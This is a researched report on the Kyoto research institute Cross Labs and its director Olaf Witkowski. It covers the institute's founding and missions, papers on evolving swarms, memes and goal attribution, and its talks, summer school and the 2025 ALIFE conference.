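# Cross Labs in Kyoto and Olaf Witkowski's research program on natural and artificial intelligence

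## How Cross Labs was founded and what it set out to do

Cross Labs is a research institute in Kyoto, Japan, that looks for principles of intelligence common to living things and machines. The Japanese AI company Cross Compass founded it in the spring of 2019, with Olaf Witkowski, a researcher in artificial life, as founding director. In early 2021, its website listed three people. Its stated aims have changed from mathematics and tools for industry to compassionate AI that benefits humanity.

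### Background concepts

Artificial life, or ALife, is the study of living systems by building them in software, robots or chemistry, including forms of life that do not exist on Earth. In Oka's University of Tsukuba course, *Introduction to Artificial Life*, students run two classic examples on a computer. One is the cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which each cell updates by a rule based only on its neighbors. The other is the boid model, a simulated flock in which each bird steers according to the birds near it. Large patterns appear in both, although nobody programmed them.

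Open-ended evolution keeps producing new kinds of things without settling into a final state. Life on Earth is the usual example. Most computer programs that imitate evolution eventually stop producing anything new, and some artificial life researchers are trying to work out what those programs lack.

Alignment, a concern from AI research, means making an AI system pursue what people intend or what is good for them. It fits a little awkwardly with the other two ideas, because ALife researchers often want a system to develop goals that nobody gave it.

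### Witkowski's route to the institute

HackerNoon's undated interview *Deep Learning Is Already Dead* describes Witkowski as chief scientist of Cross Labs, who began in AI by trying to reproduce human speech with machines. He founded Commentag in 2007, moved to Japan in 2009 and took up artificial life (ALife) in about 2010. He reasoned that recreating language properly requires knowing which features of living systems make communication possible, a question ALife researchers were already asking.

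Witkowski earned his doctorate in the computer science department of the University of Tokyo under Takashi Ikegami. According to PhilPeople's *Olaf Witkowski*, his subject was collective intelligence (groups solving problems their members could not solve alone) and neuroevolution, in which neural networks improve through variation and selection. Ikegami trained in statistical physics and has worked on artificial life for more than 20 years. In *Takashi IKEGAMI CV2023*, Ikegami (2023) lists open-ended evolution and experiments with self-moving droplets as main targets, alongside an android, a very large boid simulation and a new theory of collective intelligence. Open-ended evolution and collective intelligence later became subjects at Cross Labs.

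Witkowski then held three affiliations, partly at the same time. He was a postdoctoral fellow at the Earth-Life Science Institute, part of the Tokyo Institute of Technology. He also co-founded YHouse, a New York nonprofit for the study of awareness, AI and complex systems, and helped to set its research direction as its "research architect". The projects on his YHouse page range from the origin of neurons to "Sending Minds to the Stars". The third affiliation was with the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, whose record, *Olaf Witkowski*, lists him as a visitor in interdisciplinary studies for seven terms. In all of these posts, he was interested in how information moves among the parts of a living or artificial system, and what the whole can then do.

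The HackerNoon interview is the clearest short account of the outlook Witkowski brought to the institute. He said that artificial intelligence tries to copy human intelligence as well as possible, while artificial life (ALife) tries to understand it and then rebuild it from that understanding. He quoted the physicist Richard Feynman: "what I cannot create, I do not understand." He then made the headline's claim that deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) was dead as research, even though it worked very well and would spread through many applications. He argued that the field would stay on a plateau until someone found radically different learning principles, which ALife researchers had spent decades looking for.

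The forecast of a plateau was wrong, since deep learning has advanced enormously since then. The forecast also relied on a contrast between deep learning and ALife that is less clear than it sounds. *Motivations for Artificial Intelligence, for Deep Learning, for ALife* (Harvey, 2024) divides a century of technical work on AI into two camps. One is computational and follows "good old-fashioned AI", which programs intelligence as explicit rules and symbols. The other is cybernetic, or ALife-inspired, and Harvey credits it with making deep learning possible. If that is right, deep learning is a product of the tradition that Witkowski offered as the alternative to it. His own examples also weaken the contrast, because two of the recent trends he praised came out of deep learning. These were attention mechanisms, which are now central to large language models, and generative adversarial networks,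 in which two neural networks improve by competing.

Witkowski's preference about where a machine's goals should come from holds up better. He wanted robots with something like a baby's curiosity, which would find their own goals without hard-coded rules or large amounts of data. One way to do this is to have the agent maximize its "empowerment", roughly its capacity to influence what happens around it. An alignment researcher would want to know what keeps such goals compatible with human ones, particularly when the agent starts with a drive for more influence. In the interview, the danger comes up only in a joke that shaking a box of matter for long enough produces humans, then technology, then robots that kill all the humans.

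### Cross Compass and its reasons for a research arm

Cross Compass, founded in 2015, is an industrial AI company whose customers are mostly manufacturers. World of Print's *Epson and AI Venture Company Cross Compass Forge Capital and Business Ties* (2019) carries a February 2019 announcement that the electronics maker Seiko Epson had bought shares in the company. At the time, Cross Compass analyzed data with deep learning, sold consulting, supplied algorithms and neural networks, and offered a software environment where manufacturers could build their own AI. The company reports more than 200 projects since 2015 in a recruitment profile on the job site Daijob.

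The company's later product MANUFACIA illustrates its business. In a Japanese-language brochure, Cross Compass (2021) describes it as an easy tool for detecting and classifying anomalies and for predictive maintenance, which means servicing a machine before it breaks down. The company says factories can use it to put their experienced workers' intuition and knack into software. A cheaper version for ordinary processors lets a plant start small. The full version trains models faster on graphics chips and can run them on devices at the production line.

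A product sheet from the automation company Omron shows how this works in visual inspection. A factory trains a model on its own images or vibration data, then installs it on an industrial computer beside the line, using software licensed from Cross Compass. The model scores each item, and the system compares the score with a threshold. In the sheet's example, an item scores 37.05 against a threshold of 10.00 and fails, and processing takes a hundredth of a second. The sheet lists fewer false alarms as one selling point.

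The recorded reasons for founding Cross Labs come mostly from the institute itself. Its February 2021 "about" page says that understanding intelligent processes will let it design new tools for industry and so connect academic with industrial research. The page also cites Japan's labor shortage, which Cross Compass's recruitment profile gives as a reason for growing demand. Witkowski gave a more personal account in the interview. He had been talking with AI companies in Japan for three years and was looking for a way to spend more of his time on artificial life. Cross Compass then set up a research center and put him in charge of it.

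The two accounts are compatible but set different expectations. A company that sells inspection software would like usable tools fairly soon, but Witkowski told HackerNoon that ALife was long-term research that would solve practical problems only as a side effect of understanding nature better. He argued that problems patched within one to four years tend to come back. This long timescale makes whether MANUFACIA improved in 2020 a poor measure of the institute, but it also makes the promise to industry hard to check.

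According to Witkowski, the company founded Cross Labs. He was its founding director, the title that Sony CSL, Sony's research arm, uses in a speaker biography, though some sources call him the founder. The 2021 site lists him as director of research.

The documented ties between Cross Labs and Cross Compass are mainly people who have held roles at both. Witkowski has also been an executive officer of Cross Compass. Antoine Pasquali, the institute's research advisor, was at the same time a board director and the chief technology officer of the company. ALife 2025's *7th International Workshop on Agent-Based Modelling of Human Behaviour (ABMHuB'25)* (2025) lists the researcher Martin Biehl under "Cross Labs, Cross Compass". There is less evidence about funding. Epson bought its shares in the company about two months before the institute started work in April 2019, but the timing does not show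 that Epson's money paid for the institute.

Cross Labs has been based in Kyoto in recent years, while its parent company, Cross Compass, is based in Tokyo. PhilPeople lists both locations, and Sony CSL and the syllabus for Cross Labs' summer school also place the institute in Kyoto. However, *Olaf Witkowski*, a profile on the science publisher Frontiers' researcher network, places it in Tokyo. The institute may have started near its parent company and moved, or the profile may simply give the parent company's city.

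### Two statements of purpose

According to its 2021 page, Cross Labs "seeks to uncover the mathematical bases of all intelligent processes", in nature and in artificial environments. It also has two practical aims. The first is to help industry improve products, raise productivity and assist workers, in fields from manufacturing and medicine to marketing and finance. The second is to develop new kinds of machine intelligence that would open paths to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Cross Labs also promises a hub where universities, companies and research institutions can work together. The page's motto, "Man is a machine", comes from the eighteenth-century physician La Mettrie.

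The team on that page consisted of Witkowski, Pasquali and Nicholas Guttenberg. Pasquali's background was in deep learning, cognitive neuroscience and robots that learn in stages, as children do. Guttenberg had trained in computational physics and had studied how patterns emerge in turbulent flows, swarms and simulated chemistries. At Cross Labs he worked on systems of many interacting AI agents. He also took part in a collaboration between Cross Compass and GoodAI, a Czech organization that the institute listed as a partner. The institute's other listed partners were the Tokyo Institute of Technology, the University of Tokyo, Hokkaido University, Monash University in Australia and the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology.

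On a later homepage, headlined *Radically Reimagining the Future of Intelligence*, the institute says it builds "innovative, compassionate, and ethical AI technologies that support, elevate, and benefit humanity". The mathematical bases of intelligence and the factory no longer appear. AGI appears only as the subject of a recorded talk by the computer scientist Julian Togelius, who argues that we do not know what the term means.

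The homepage is undated but seems most likely to be from between 2022 and 2024. It advertises a talk called "Machine Love" by the AI researcher Joel Lehman, who published a paper with that title in early 2023. It also lists the Tokyo Institute of Technology as a partner, and that university merged into the new Institute of Science Tokyo in October 2024. The page could be later, since other organizations' websites often keep a university's old name after it changes.

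Apart from the wording, the two pages show little change. The same three people make up the team. The Okinawa institute and GoodAI are no longer listed as partners, and the two new names, the Earth-Life Science Institute and a center for the study of human nature, AI and neuroscience, belong to universities that were already partners. The homepage divides the research into six fields and lists dozens of topics, but not ethics, safety or alignment. Some of the difference in tone may come from comparing a homepage, which is meant to make an impression, with an "about" page, which is meant to explain.

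Still, the new language seems to have reflected Witkowski's own interests and not only a web designer's choice. His PhilPeople biography, which dates from 2021 or later, describes his research as expanding human capacities through "empathic and trustworthy AI", starting with a deep mathematical understanding of intelligence. On that reading, the old mission became a means to the new one. The biography also lists him as a co-founder of the Center for the Study of Apparent Selves, an institute in Kathmandu that works on Buddhist philosophy and AI ethics. Compassion is a central idea in Buddhism, so the center is a plausible source for the word on the homepage.

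### Leadership and other posts in 2026

The website of ALife 2025 (2025), the field's main conference, held in Kyoto in October 2025, lists Witkowski as director of Cross Labs and Alyssa Adams as deputy director. This is the most recent dated evidence of who runs the institute. By then the staff had grown and included Biehl, Jean Alfonso-Decena, Luc Caspar and Benjamin Calvert. The conference's social media account, ALIFE Conference 2025, credits the last three as Cross Labs team members for their work on a project with young students.

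Witkowski has also become president of the International Society for Artificial Life, the field's professional body, after serving as its vice president. An undated speaker profile, Better Societies' *Olaf Witkowski*, lists him as president of the society and a research scientist at Cross Labs. He may have handed over the directorship, or the profile may just be imprecise.

Witkowski's newest post is at Cognisee, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. On May 14, 2026, Cognisee (2026) announced from San Francisco that he had joined as co-founder and chief scientist after a year of research collaboration. The company aims to build AI that learns from knowledge people rarely write down, such as expert judgment and physical skill. Its long-term goal is a "plural, collective form of superintelligence" spread across people, machines and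 institutions. Its founder and chief executive, Ahmer Inam, earlier led AI and data work at large companies, according to XPRIZE's *Ahmer Inam*. In a second announcement, on June 1, Cognisee (2026) again quoted Witkowski as co-founder, on the history of intelligence as a history of new forms of coordination.

The May announcement lists Witkowski's research posts in Princeton, at MIT and in Tokyo but does not mention Cross Labs. The omission does not show that he has left, since he has held several posts at once for most of his career. His argument in the announcement is a milder version of the one he made to HackerNoon: "Scaling models is not the same as understanding intelligence."

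## What its researchers have studied and found

Cross Labs divides its research into machine, human, brain, life, complex and social intelligence on its homepage, *Radically Reimagining the Future of Intelligence*. These fields overlap, with information theory, for example, listed under both machine and complex intelligence. The published work is narrower than the list. Three papers from 2022, 2024 and 2025 that name Cross Labs on their title pages deal with goals, beliefs and open-endedness, which belong mostly to life and complex intelligence. Two papers that Witkowski and Guttenberg published under other affiliations deal with swarms and communicating agents, which belong to social and machine intelligence. None of the five involves brain recordings or human subjects, although the homepage lists brain decoding and fMRI experiments. Witkowski's papers on care and on the moral status of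 artificial life don't fit neatly under any of the six headings.

Affiliations don't always show which papers count as the institute's work. The swarm paper is from March 2019, a month before Cross Labs began operating, and its title page lists Witkowski's earlier employers. Guttenberg's paper lists only GoodAI, although he was on the Cross Labs team when it came out in 2021. Both papers are better evidence of what the researchers brought to Cross Labs than of what the institute produced.

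### Swarms that evolve their own coordination

In *How to Make Swarms Open-Ended?*, Witkowski and Ikegami (2019) proposed three remedies for simulated evolution's tendency to stall: communication between agents, concurrency (agents act and reproduce without a shared clock), and complexity, which can just mean having more agents.

Their model starts from the boid flock. In the classic version, each simulated bird follows fixed rules: avoid crowding, match the neighbors' heading and steer toward the middle of the group. Witkowski and Ikegami dropped these rules and gave each agent a small neural network, which it inherits from its parent. The simulation then repeats four steps:

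1. Each agent receives signals from neighbors within 50 units. It senses two channels from six directions, which makes 12 inputs, and closer neighbors count for more.
2. The network turns these inputs into two steering angles and two outgoing signals.
3. The agent moves at a fixed speed and gains or loses energy according to the task.
4. An agent with enough energy produces a mutated copy of itself. An agent with none left disappears.

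In the first task, agents had to find food that they could not sense. They evolved to swarm using only one another's signals, and those that swarmed found more food than those that did not. In one run of a million steps, the groups became denser around step 400,000. The suggested explanation is that agents that turn toward each other may slow down, which keeps some of them near food, and those agents then reproduce faster. If so, the signals need not carry information about where the food is.

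Witkowski and Ikegami also had the agents play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which everyone gains from cooperation but each player does better by defecting. An extra output in each agent's network determined whether it cooperated or defected with all its neighbors at once. About half the agents cooperated at the start, but cooperation soon collapsed. After roughly 50,000 steps, a cluster of cooperators grew large enough to survive. Defectors then invaded it, and either the cooperators moved away or the cycle started over. Movement made cooperation harder to start but more stable in the long run, compared with a version in which agents stayed still.

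In the last study, the behavior of a simpler flock without neural networks changed noticeably as the number of boids rose from 2,048 to 524,288 at constant density. The researchers then gave evolving agents a noisy sense of where food was. Without noise in that sense, agents that signaled did slightly worse than silent ones, because the signals added noise. Once the food sense was noisy enough, signaling helped, because a swarm could average out its members' mistakes. The published curves average 10 runs at each of three noise levels.

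Nobody programmed the coordination and cooperation in these results, though the researchers did decide what earned energy. The results do not show open-ended evolution. Witkowski and Ikegami write that they "do not bring a proof that the phenomenon is truly open-ended", which might require communication that keeps growing more complex. A population could still be varied after a million steps even if it had stopped producing anything new.

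A later paper, *Swarm Systems as a Platform for Open-Ended Evolutionary Dynamics* (2024), makes a similar case for large, mixed swarms, because they have a vast space of possible designs and withstand disturbance well. It warns against evolving them to maximize a chosen score and favors "implicit fitness", in which survival in the simulated world determines which individuals reproduce. Witkowski and Ikegami's energy rule partly does this, although they still measured success at set tasks.

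### Messages that evolve alongside their carriers

In *Bootstrapping of memetic from genetic evolution via inter-agent selection pressures*, Guttenberg and Rosa (2021) looked for novelty in the messages agents pass to one another. They wanted to know whether these messages could become memes (ideas that replicate, in the biologist Richard Dawkins's original sense) and evolve separately from the agents. They hoped a kind of culture would eventually help artificial agents learn.

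Their agents are neural networks on a grid. A message has ten positions with three values each, and every value is +1 or −1, so there are about a billion possible messages. On each step, an agent receives 24 messages from the 5-by-5 square around it and keeps up to 100 in memory. It weighs the stored messages, selects one, updates its internal state and sends a message of its own. Agents occasionally copy themselves, with mutations, into neighboring sites. In the main experiment, an agent's chance of copying itself depended partly on how often others selected its messages.

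With that last rule, agents copied messages accurately while new ones kept becoming common, over a run of 300,000 steps that took about six weeks. Without it, the simulation settled into a fixed set of dominant messages. Guttenberg and Rosa say this continuing turnover may be necessary for an open-ended learning system but is not sufficient.

When the agents also had to control a simulated two-legged walker, the memes neither helped nor hindered them. This may be because messages could influence the part of the network that controlled walking, but that part could not influence the messages, so agents had no direct way to pass on what they had learned. Guttenberg and Rosa planned to change this in later experiments.

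Copying was partly built into the main experiments. A shortcut from the selected message to the outgoing one made agents inclined from the start to repeat what they received, although evolution could remove that bias. The steady supply of new messages is the more interesting result, because the shortcut alone did not produce it.

### The missing test for open-endedness

Researchers do not agree on a test for open-endedness, so neither simulation could be shown conclusively to be open-ended or not. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) reviews this problem. The title page lists Adams and Witkowski under Cross Labs, and Lisa Soros under Barnard College in New York. The paper compares artificial life with computational creativity (the attempt to build creative machines) to examine whether the two research fields have the same goal. It contains no model or measurements.

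Researchers define open-ended evolution in many ways, while creativity has a fairly standard definition. A creative product or process must be new and valuable, and some researchers add that it must be surprising. One definition of open-ended evolution requires far more possible types than individuals in the population. Guttenberg and Rosa's simulation meets that condition by design because it allows a billion possible messages, but a generator of random noise would too. Another definition requires new kinds of adaptive responses to new kinds of challenges. It is much less clear that memes that made no difference to the agents' task would meet this one.

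Soros and colleagues also describe an approach that starts from signs that a system is *not* open-ended: a lack of change, novelty, growing complexity, ecological diversity and major transitions such as the move from single cells to bodies. This approach allows for degrees of open-endedness, but nobody has worked out how to rank them. They also cite the researcher Tim Taylor, who in 2002 distinguished creativity from the ability to keep producing more of the same indefinitely. For Taylor, creativity meant evolving new ways of sensing and interacting with the world.

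In 2014, Soros and Kenneth Stanley had addressed the practical side of this question by proposing four conditions for open-ended evolution. As Witkowski and Ikegami summarize them, individuals must meet some nontrivial minimum standard, be able to create novelty, act autonomously and have access to unlimited memory. Researchers can use conditions like these to decide what to build, but the 2024 review explains why it is hard to tell whether such systems work.

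### When a machine can count as having a goal

Biehl's work starts instead with a machine that already exists. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) asked when someone may justifiably describe a physical system as having beliefs and goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had proposed treating a system as a rational agent if doing so improves predictions of its behavior. Biehl and Virgo used consistency as the criterion instead of prediction, requiring the system's physical workings to fit the description exactly.

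They consider a machine with an internal state *m*. On each input, it moves to a new state and produces an output that depends only on its state. An observer then proposes a decision problem that the machine might be solving, in the form of a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), where an agent must act without seeing the true state of the world. The POMDP specifies the hidden states, how actions change them, which inputs they tend to produce and how good each outcome is. The observer also supplies a map ψ that assigns to each machine state probabilities over the hidden states, which serve as the machine's belief.

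The interpretation is valid if it meets two conditions:

- When an input takes the machine from state *m* to state *m′*, the belief ψ(*m′*) must be exactly what Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, gives from ψ(*m*), the machine's action and the input.
- In every state, the output ω(*m*) must equal π(ψ(*m*)), where π is the optimal policy, the rule that picks the best long-run action for each belief.

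An earlier paper, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor's *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021), dealt only with beliefs. The condition on actions introduces a goal.

Biehl and Virgo's example uses a small decision problem that Edward Sondik published in 1978. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, which the observer reads as the probability that the world is in hidden state 1 rather than 2. The machine outputs action 1 when the number is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise.

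Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.5 for hidden state 1, so it takes action 2. Under that action, the world stays in hidden state 1 with probability 0.5 and moves there from hidden state 2 with probability 0.4. Before the next input, the probability of hidden state 1 is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.45. Input 2 then arrives, which has a probability of 0.1 in hidden state 1 and 0.6 in hidden state 2. Bayes' rule lowers the probability of hidden state 1 to (0.45 × 0.1) ÷ (0.45 × 0.1 + 0.55 × 0.6) = 0.12.

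The machine's own rule contains no probabilities. For this input, it replaces *m* with −1/5 − 12/(5*m* − 40), which also comes to 0.12 when *m* is 0.5. Two more steps show the action changing:

| Step | State before | Action | Input | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 2 | 2 | 0.120 |
| 2 | 0.120 | 2 | 2 | 0.105 |
| 3 | 0.105 | 1 | 1 | 0.227 |

The state falls below 0.1188 after the second step, so the machine switches to action 1. It returns to action 2 after the third.

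The values attached to the actions define the machine's goal. Action 1 has a value of 4 in hidden state 1 and −4 in hidden state 2, and action 2 has values of 0 and −3. Biehl and Virgo label these values as rewards, but the machine's policy makes sense only if they are costs, as the title of Sondik's paper suggests. Action 1 is then the worse choice in hidden state 1 and the better choice in hidden state 2. Based on immediate cost alone, the machine should switch actions when the probability of hidden state 1 is 0.2. Taking later steps into account lowers this threshold to 0.1188. The mislabeling does not affect the belief updates.

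The example proves that some machines meet the definition, though this is less surprising because Biehl and Virgo built the machine from a known solution. It does not show that any animal or robot meets the definition, which excludes approximate reasoning, and they do not present their assumptions as realistic for living things. The goal is also part of the interpretation, and the machine never receives the rewards. The picture of the world attributed to it can be consistent but wrong.

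### When doing a job implies having a model

The most recent Cross Labs paper, *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), assumes much less than perfect rationality. In 1970, the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued that anything that controls a system well has to be a model of it. Artificial life researchers have since built many agents that work with no apparent internal model. Virgo and colleagues point out that the original proof covered only some regulators, and they prove a different version that covers all regulators within their framework.

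The agent has a state *x* and the environment has a state *y*. At each step, the agent acts, the environment changes and returns a sensor reading, and the agent's state updates. An observer chooses a "good set" G of combinations of *x* and *y*. For a thermostat, G might contain every combination in which the room is between 19°C and 25°C. The agent is a good regulator if G contains a smaller, non-empty set R that the combined system never leaves once inside.

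The observer can then read beliefs off R. When the agent is in state *x*, its belief is the list of all environment states *y* paired with *x* in R. If the true environment state is on that list, then after the next action and sensor reading the new environment state must be on the list for the agent's new state, because the combined system is still in R. The beliefs therefore update as a careful reasoner's would, never ruling out a state that is still possible, though they may become vaguer than the evidence requires because the definition allows forgetting. Because R lies inside G, the agent's goal is met in every state it considers possible. The proof also works in reverse, so an agent regulates exactly when it has suitable beliefs.

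The theorem is so general that it applies even to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state and does its job by existing, so its belief under the theorem never changes. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. Most agents fall between the two, and the paper offers no measure of where. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's practical conclusion that a designer should always begin by building a model.

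The theorem covers systems that change in discrete steps without randomness, and extending it to random ones is not straightforward. It allows for an agent that sees only part of its environment, whereas the related paper *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) had required a controller that sees everything it controls, which rules out most animals and robots.

### The common thread and the problem of scale

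These papers examine the conditions under which goals, novelty or cooperation arise without anyone specifying them. Witkowski and Guttenberg set up a simulated world and watched what evolved. Biehl and Virgo worked out what must be true of a system before anyone can attribute a goal to it. The two approaches are complementary, because researchers who hope that goals will emerge in a simulation need a way to recognize them.

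Small simulations may reveal little about large trained models. Witkowski and Ikegami's agents had 37 neurons each, while a large language model has billions of adjustable parameters and learns from human writing. The swarm results support this concern, because flocks behaved differently as they grew. *BADGER* (2019), a GoodAI paper on learning through communication among many agents, listed scaling to harder problems among the things still to be shown.

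In Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton, an empty cell comes alive if it has exactly three live neighbors, and a live cell survives with two or three. Lenia replaces on and off with a continuous range of values and updates them in small time steps. In *Glaberish*, a 2022 paper from the University of Vermont, Davis and Bongard gave empty and occupied cells separate rules in a Lenia-like system. One of the resulting automata kept changing long after a comparable Lenia automaton had settled. Its final local disorder averaged 3.95 bits over eight runs, compared with 1.18 for the Lenia automaton.

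Both systems support gliders, patterns that hold together as they move. Some gliders fall apart in a finer simulation, even though it should reproduce them more faithfully. In *Intention to explore the role of discretization in the emergence of self-organization* (2022), one Lenia glider survived 512 steps with a time step of 0.33 but broke down at both 0.99 and 0.11. It also vanished after 410 steps when the computer used more precise numbers. Another glider survived finer steps. Davis (2024), in *Discretization-Dependent Dissolution of Gliders in (Dis)Continuous Systems*, found the same fragility in other systems, including a simulated chemical reaction. If a lifelike pattern can depend on rounding errors, researchers have to check that a result survives changes to the simulation before applying it elsewhere.

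This problem affects the formal work less, because its proofs do not depend on a system's size. Biehl and Virgo chose a type of machine general enough to describe the computers that control most artificial agents. But a large trained network is unlikely to follow Bayes' rule exactly, and checking every state would be infeasible. The 2025 theorem's conditions are easier to satisfy, but the model it guarantees may be as empty as the doorstop's. Virgo and colleagues suggest that the theorem could provide groundwork for machine learning research that extracts models of the world from trained agents. This would connect the theorem to large systems, but they have not done that work.

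The best reply is to carry over the methods and test the findings again. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) proposes treating groups of language-model agents as an artificial life system that researchers can build, observe and disturb. These groups have memory, persistence and feedback, much like the older simulations. A researcher could repeat Guttenberg and Rosa's comparison with language models and see whether new ideas still stop appearing when agents have no influence over which agents are copied. The paper also suggests that such groups could "in principle" produce knowledge of their own, beyond the tasks people give them. That hypothesis has to be tested with language-model agents, because the small simulations cannot settle it.

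## The talks, workshops, summer school and conference it has organized

Cross Labs' events have covered a wider range of subjects than its papers. The institute has run a series of talks, two themed events and a summer school, on subjects including love, consciousness and the meaning of general intelligence. Witkowski and Adams also chaired the field's main conference in 2025, and both have taken part in other groups' events.

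### The Cross Roads talks

Cross Roads is a series of recorded talks, free to watch from the institute's homepage, *Radically Reimagining the Future of Intelligence*. The six talks there are undated. Fernando Rosas spoke about emergence, Guillaume Dumas about human thought as both a biological and a social process, and Mizuki Oka about building a research society for artificial life in Japan. Ryota Kanai proposed that consciousness lets a creature represent events its senses are not currently picking up.

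Joel Lehman's talk, "Machine Love", comes closest to alignment. It is about learning systems that are highly efficient economically but cannot understand, care about or love people. Lehman makes the full argument in *Machine Love* (2023). Most recommendation systems treat a person's choices as proof of what that person wants, an assumption economists call revealed preference. If this assumption were always true, addiction could never be a mistake. The assumption does little harm when what attracts people is also good for them. But once companies can engineer products that are very attractive and not very satisfying, a system that maximizes engagement works against its users.

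Lehman illustrated this with a simulation called Maslow's gridworld, named after the psychologist Abraham Maslow. An agent on a grid has five needs in a fixed order: survival, safety, belonging, esteem and self-actualization. It always pursues the lowest need that has fallen below a threshold. Each useful cell has a salience (how attractive it is) and a replenishment rate (how fast it satisfies the need). The agent remembers the cells it has found and returns to the most salient one.

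In the supportive version, salience is proportional to replenishment, so the agent gets what it needs and moves up the hierarchy. The adversarial version adds very salient belonging cells that replenish slowly, much like a social media feed for a lonely person. The agent stays at them longer and meets its higher needs less well. This outcome largely follows from Lehman's choice to build an agent that chases salience. The model shows how engagement and well-being can diverge, but it doesn't measure how far they have diverged for real people.

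Lehman's remedy is to treat love as a practical skill of supporting another person's growth, which a machine could have without feeling anything. The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm divided this skill into care, responsiveness, respect for the other person's autonomy, and knowledge of that person. Lehman's first experiments suggested that language models already had some of the psychological knowledge it requires. Respecting autonomy is harder, because a system that acts on what people need rather than what they choose could easily become paternalistic. Lehman also declines to reduce flourishing to a single measure, which makes it difficult to check whether a system is supporting someone or steering them.

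Julian Togelius, of New York University, doubted AGI because, he claimed, we have never seen general intelligence in either natural or artificial minds. On this view, a machine that matched human intelligence would not be general either. The obvious reply is that the usual definition of AGI requires only human breadth, which we have already seen in people.

Togelius suggested a practical test in NYU's *How games teach AI to learn for itself*, where he says that a system able to play the hundred most popular games in an app store reasonably well would have "something akin to general intelligence". This would measure breadth, but only across games that people designed for other people. His complaint in the same article that AI is good at "only what it does" is out of date, since a single language model now handles a wide range of tasks. How to define general intelligence remains an open question,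 and it was an awkward one for his hosts, who had promised in 2021 to open paths to AGI.

### Two themed events

Cross Labs' Kyoto office hosted the Creativity Unleashed workshop online from April 24 to 28, 2023. In *Speaking at Creativity Unleashed workshop*, Taylor (2023) reports giving an invited talk on the last day, "Living Space: Substrates suitable for the open-ended evolution of creative behaviours". The talk was part of a session on creative embodiment and "the Creative Brilliance of Nature", the only session Taylor names.

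A substrate here is the medium in which evolution happens, including the simulated world's space, materials and physical laws. It matters for creativity in Taylor's sense, which requires new ways to sense and act. In Witkowski and Ikegami's swarm, for example, agents could evolve new uses for their inputs and signals, but not new senses. A richer substrate would let organisms build sensors from the world's materials.

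The other event, "After Babel: The Quest for Universal Communication", is undated. In a recorded panel, six speakers, including the neuroscientist Nao Tsuchiya and the psychologist Nick Chater, discussed the limits of what people can perceive and how perception helps them communicate. Cross Compass sponsored it. The recording is on the institute's YouTube channel, which has had about 1,460 subscribers, so the audience for these events is probably small and specialized.

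### The summer school and Daisyworld

The Cross Labs ALife Summer School, or CLASS, met in person on four Thursdays in 2025. ALIFE Conference 2025 describes it as an introduction to the field for secondary school students, children and lifelong learners. Cross Labs' syllabus, *CLASSS* (2025), calls it a prototype for later teaching.

The first session, on August 21, introduced artificial life and the problem of defining life. On August 28, students tried out three systems and began looking for a question. On September 4, they turned an idea into a hypothesis, asked what result would count against it, and ran the experiment. The last session, on September 11, covered how to write and talk about research, and Cross Labs scientists described their own work.

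One of the three systems was a cellular automaton program that produces textures and gliders. Another used reservoir computing, in which a fixed network turns an input into complicated activity and only a simple output layer is trained on that activity. Students used it to control agents in standard reinforcement learning tasks, where an agent learns from rewards.

The third system was Daisyworld, which Andrew Watson and James Lovelock introduced in 1983. Lovelock had argued that living things help keep the Earth habitable, and critics answered that this would require foresight. Daisyworld is an imaginary planet that regulates its temperature without foresight.

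In the original model, white daisies reflect 75% of the sunlight that reaches them, black daisies 25% and bare soil 50%. Both kinds grow best at 22.5°C. Between about 5°C and 40°C, their growth rate is

1 − 0.003265 × (22.5 − *T*)²

where *T* is the temperature of the daisy's own patch. White patches are cooler than the planet's average and black patches are warmer. The table compares a nearly bare planet with the same planet after white daisies have covered a fifth of it, under the same sun.

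| Planet | Average temperature | White patch | White growth rate | Black patch | Black growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly bare | 26.9°C | 21.9°C | 1.00 | 31.9°C | 0.71 |
| One-fifth white | 19.1°C | 15.1°C | 0.82 | 25.1°C | 0.98 |

At first, the planet is too warm and white daisies grow faster. As they spread, the planet reflects more sunlight and cools. Black daisies then grow faster and warm it again. Because daisies also die at a steady rate and need bare soil to spread into, the two populations settle into a balance that keeps the planet livable. If the sun slowly brightens, the balance shifts toward white daisies and the temperature changes little, until they can no longer cool the planet enough and die out.

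The daisies are a good test case for Virgo and colleagues' theorem because they regulate the planet's temperature without being given a target and without any obvious model of the sun. This regulation depends on the convenient assumption that whatever cools a white daisy's own patch also cools the planet, so a change that helps one daisy also helps the rest. Real organisms often gain from doing things that harm their surroundings.

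Some of the students developed the idea further and, according to ALIFE Conference 2025, showed a simulation inspired by Daisyworld at the conference in October.

### ALIFE 2025 in Kyoto

The ALIFE 2025 conference ran from October 6 to 10, 2025, in Kyoto and online. Its website lists Witkowski as general chair, Adams as vice chair, and Ikegami and David Ha, chief executive of the Tokyo company Sakana AI, as advisors (ALIFE 2025, 2025). The conference is the largest event Cross Labs' leaders have run, but it belongs to an annual series, and the International Society for Artificial Life supported it.

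The theme, "Ciphers of Life", covered how living things encode information, form internal languages and exchange hidden signals with their environment. Keynote speakers included Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, Chris Kempes of the Santa Fe Institute and the philosopher Anna Ciaunica, with the biologist Michael Levin and the physicist Stephen Wolfram speaking online. On October 9, Agüera y Arcas joined a panel on whether self-organization offers a new paradigm of intelligence, in the *Artificial Life Special Session* (2025).

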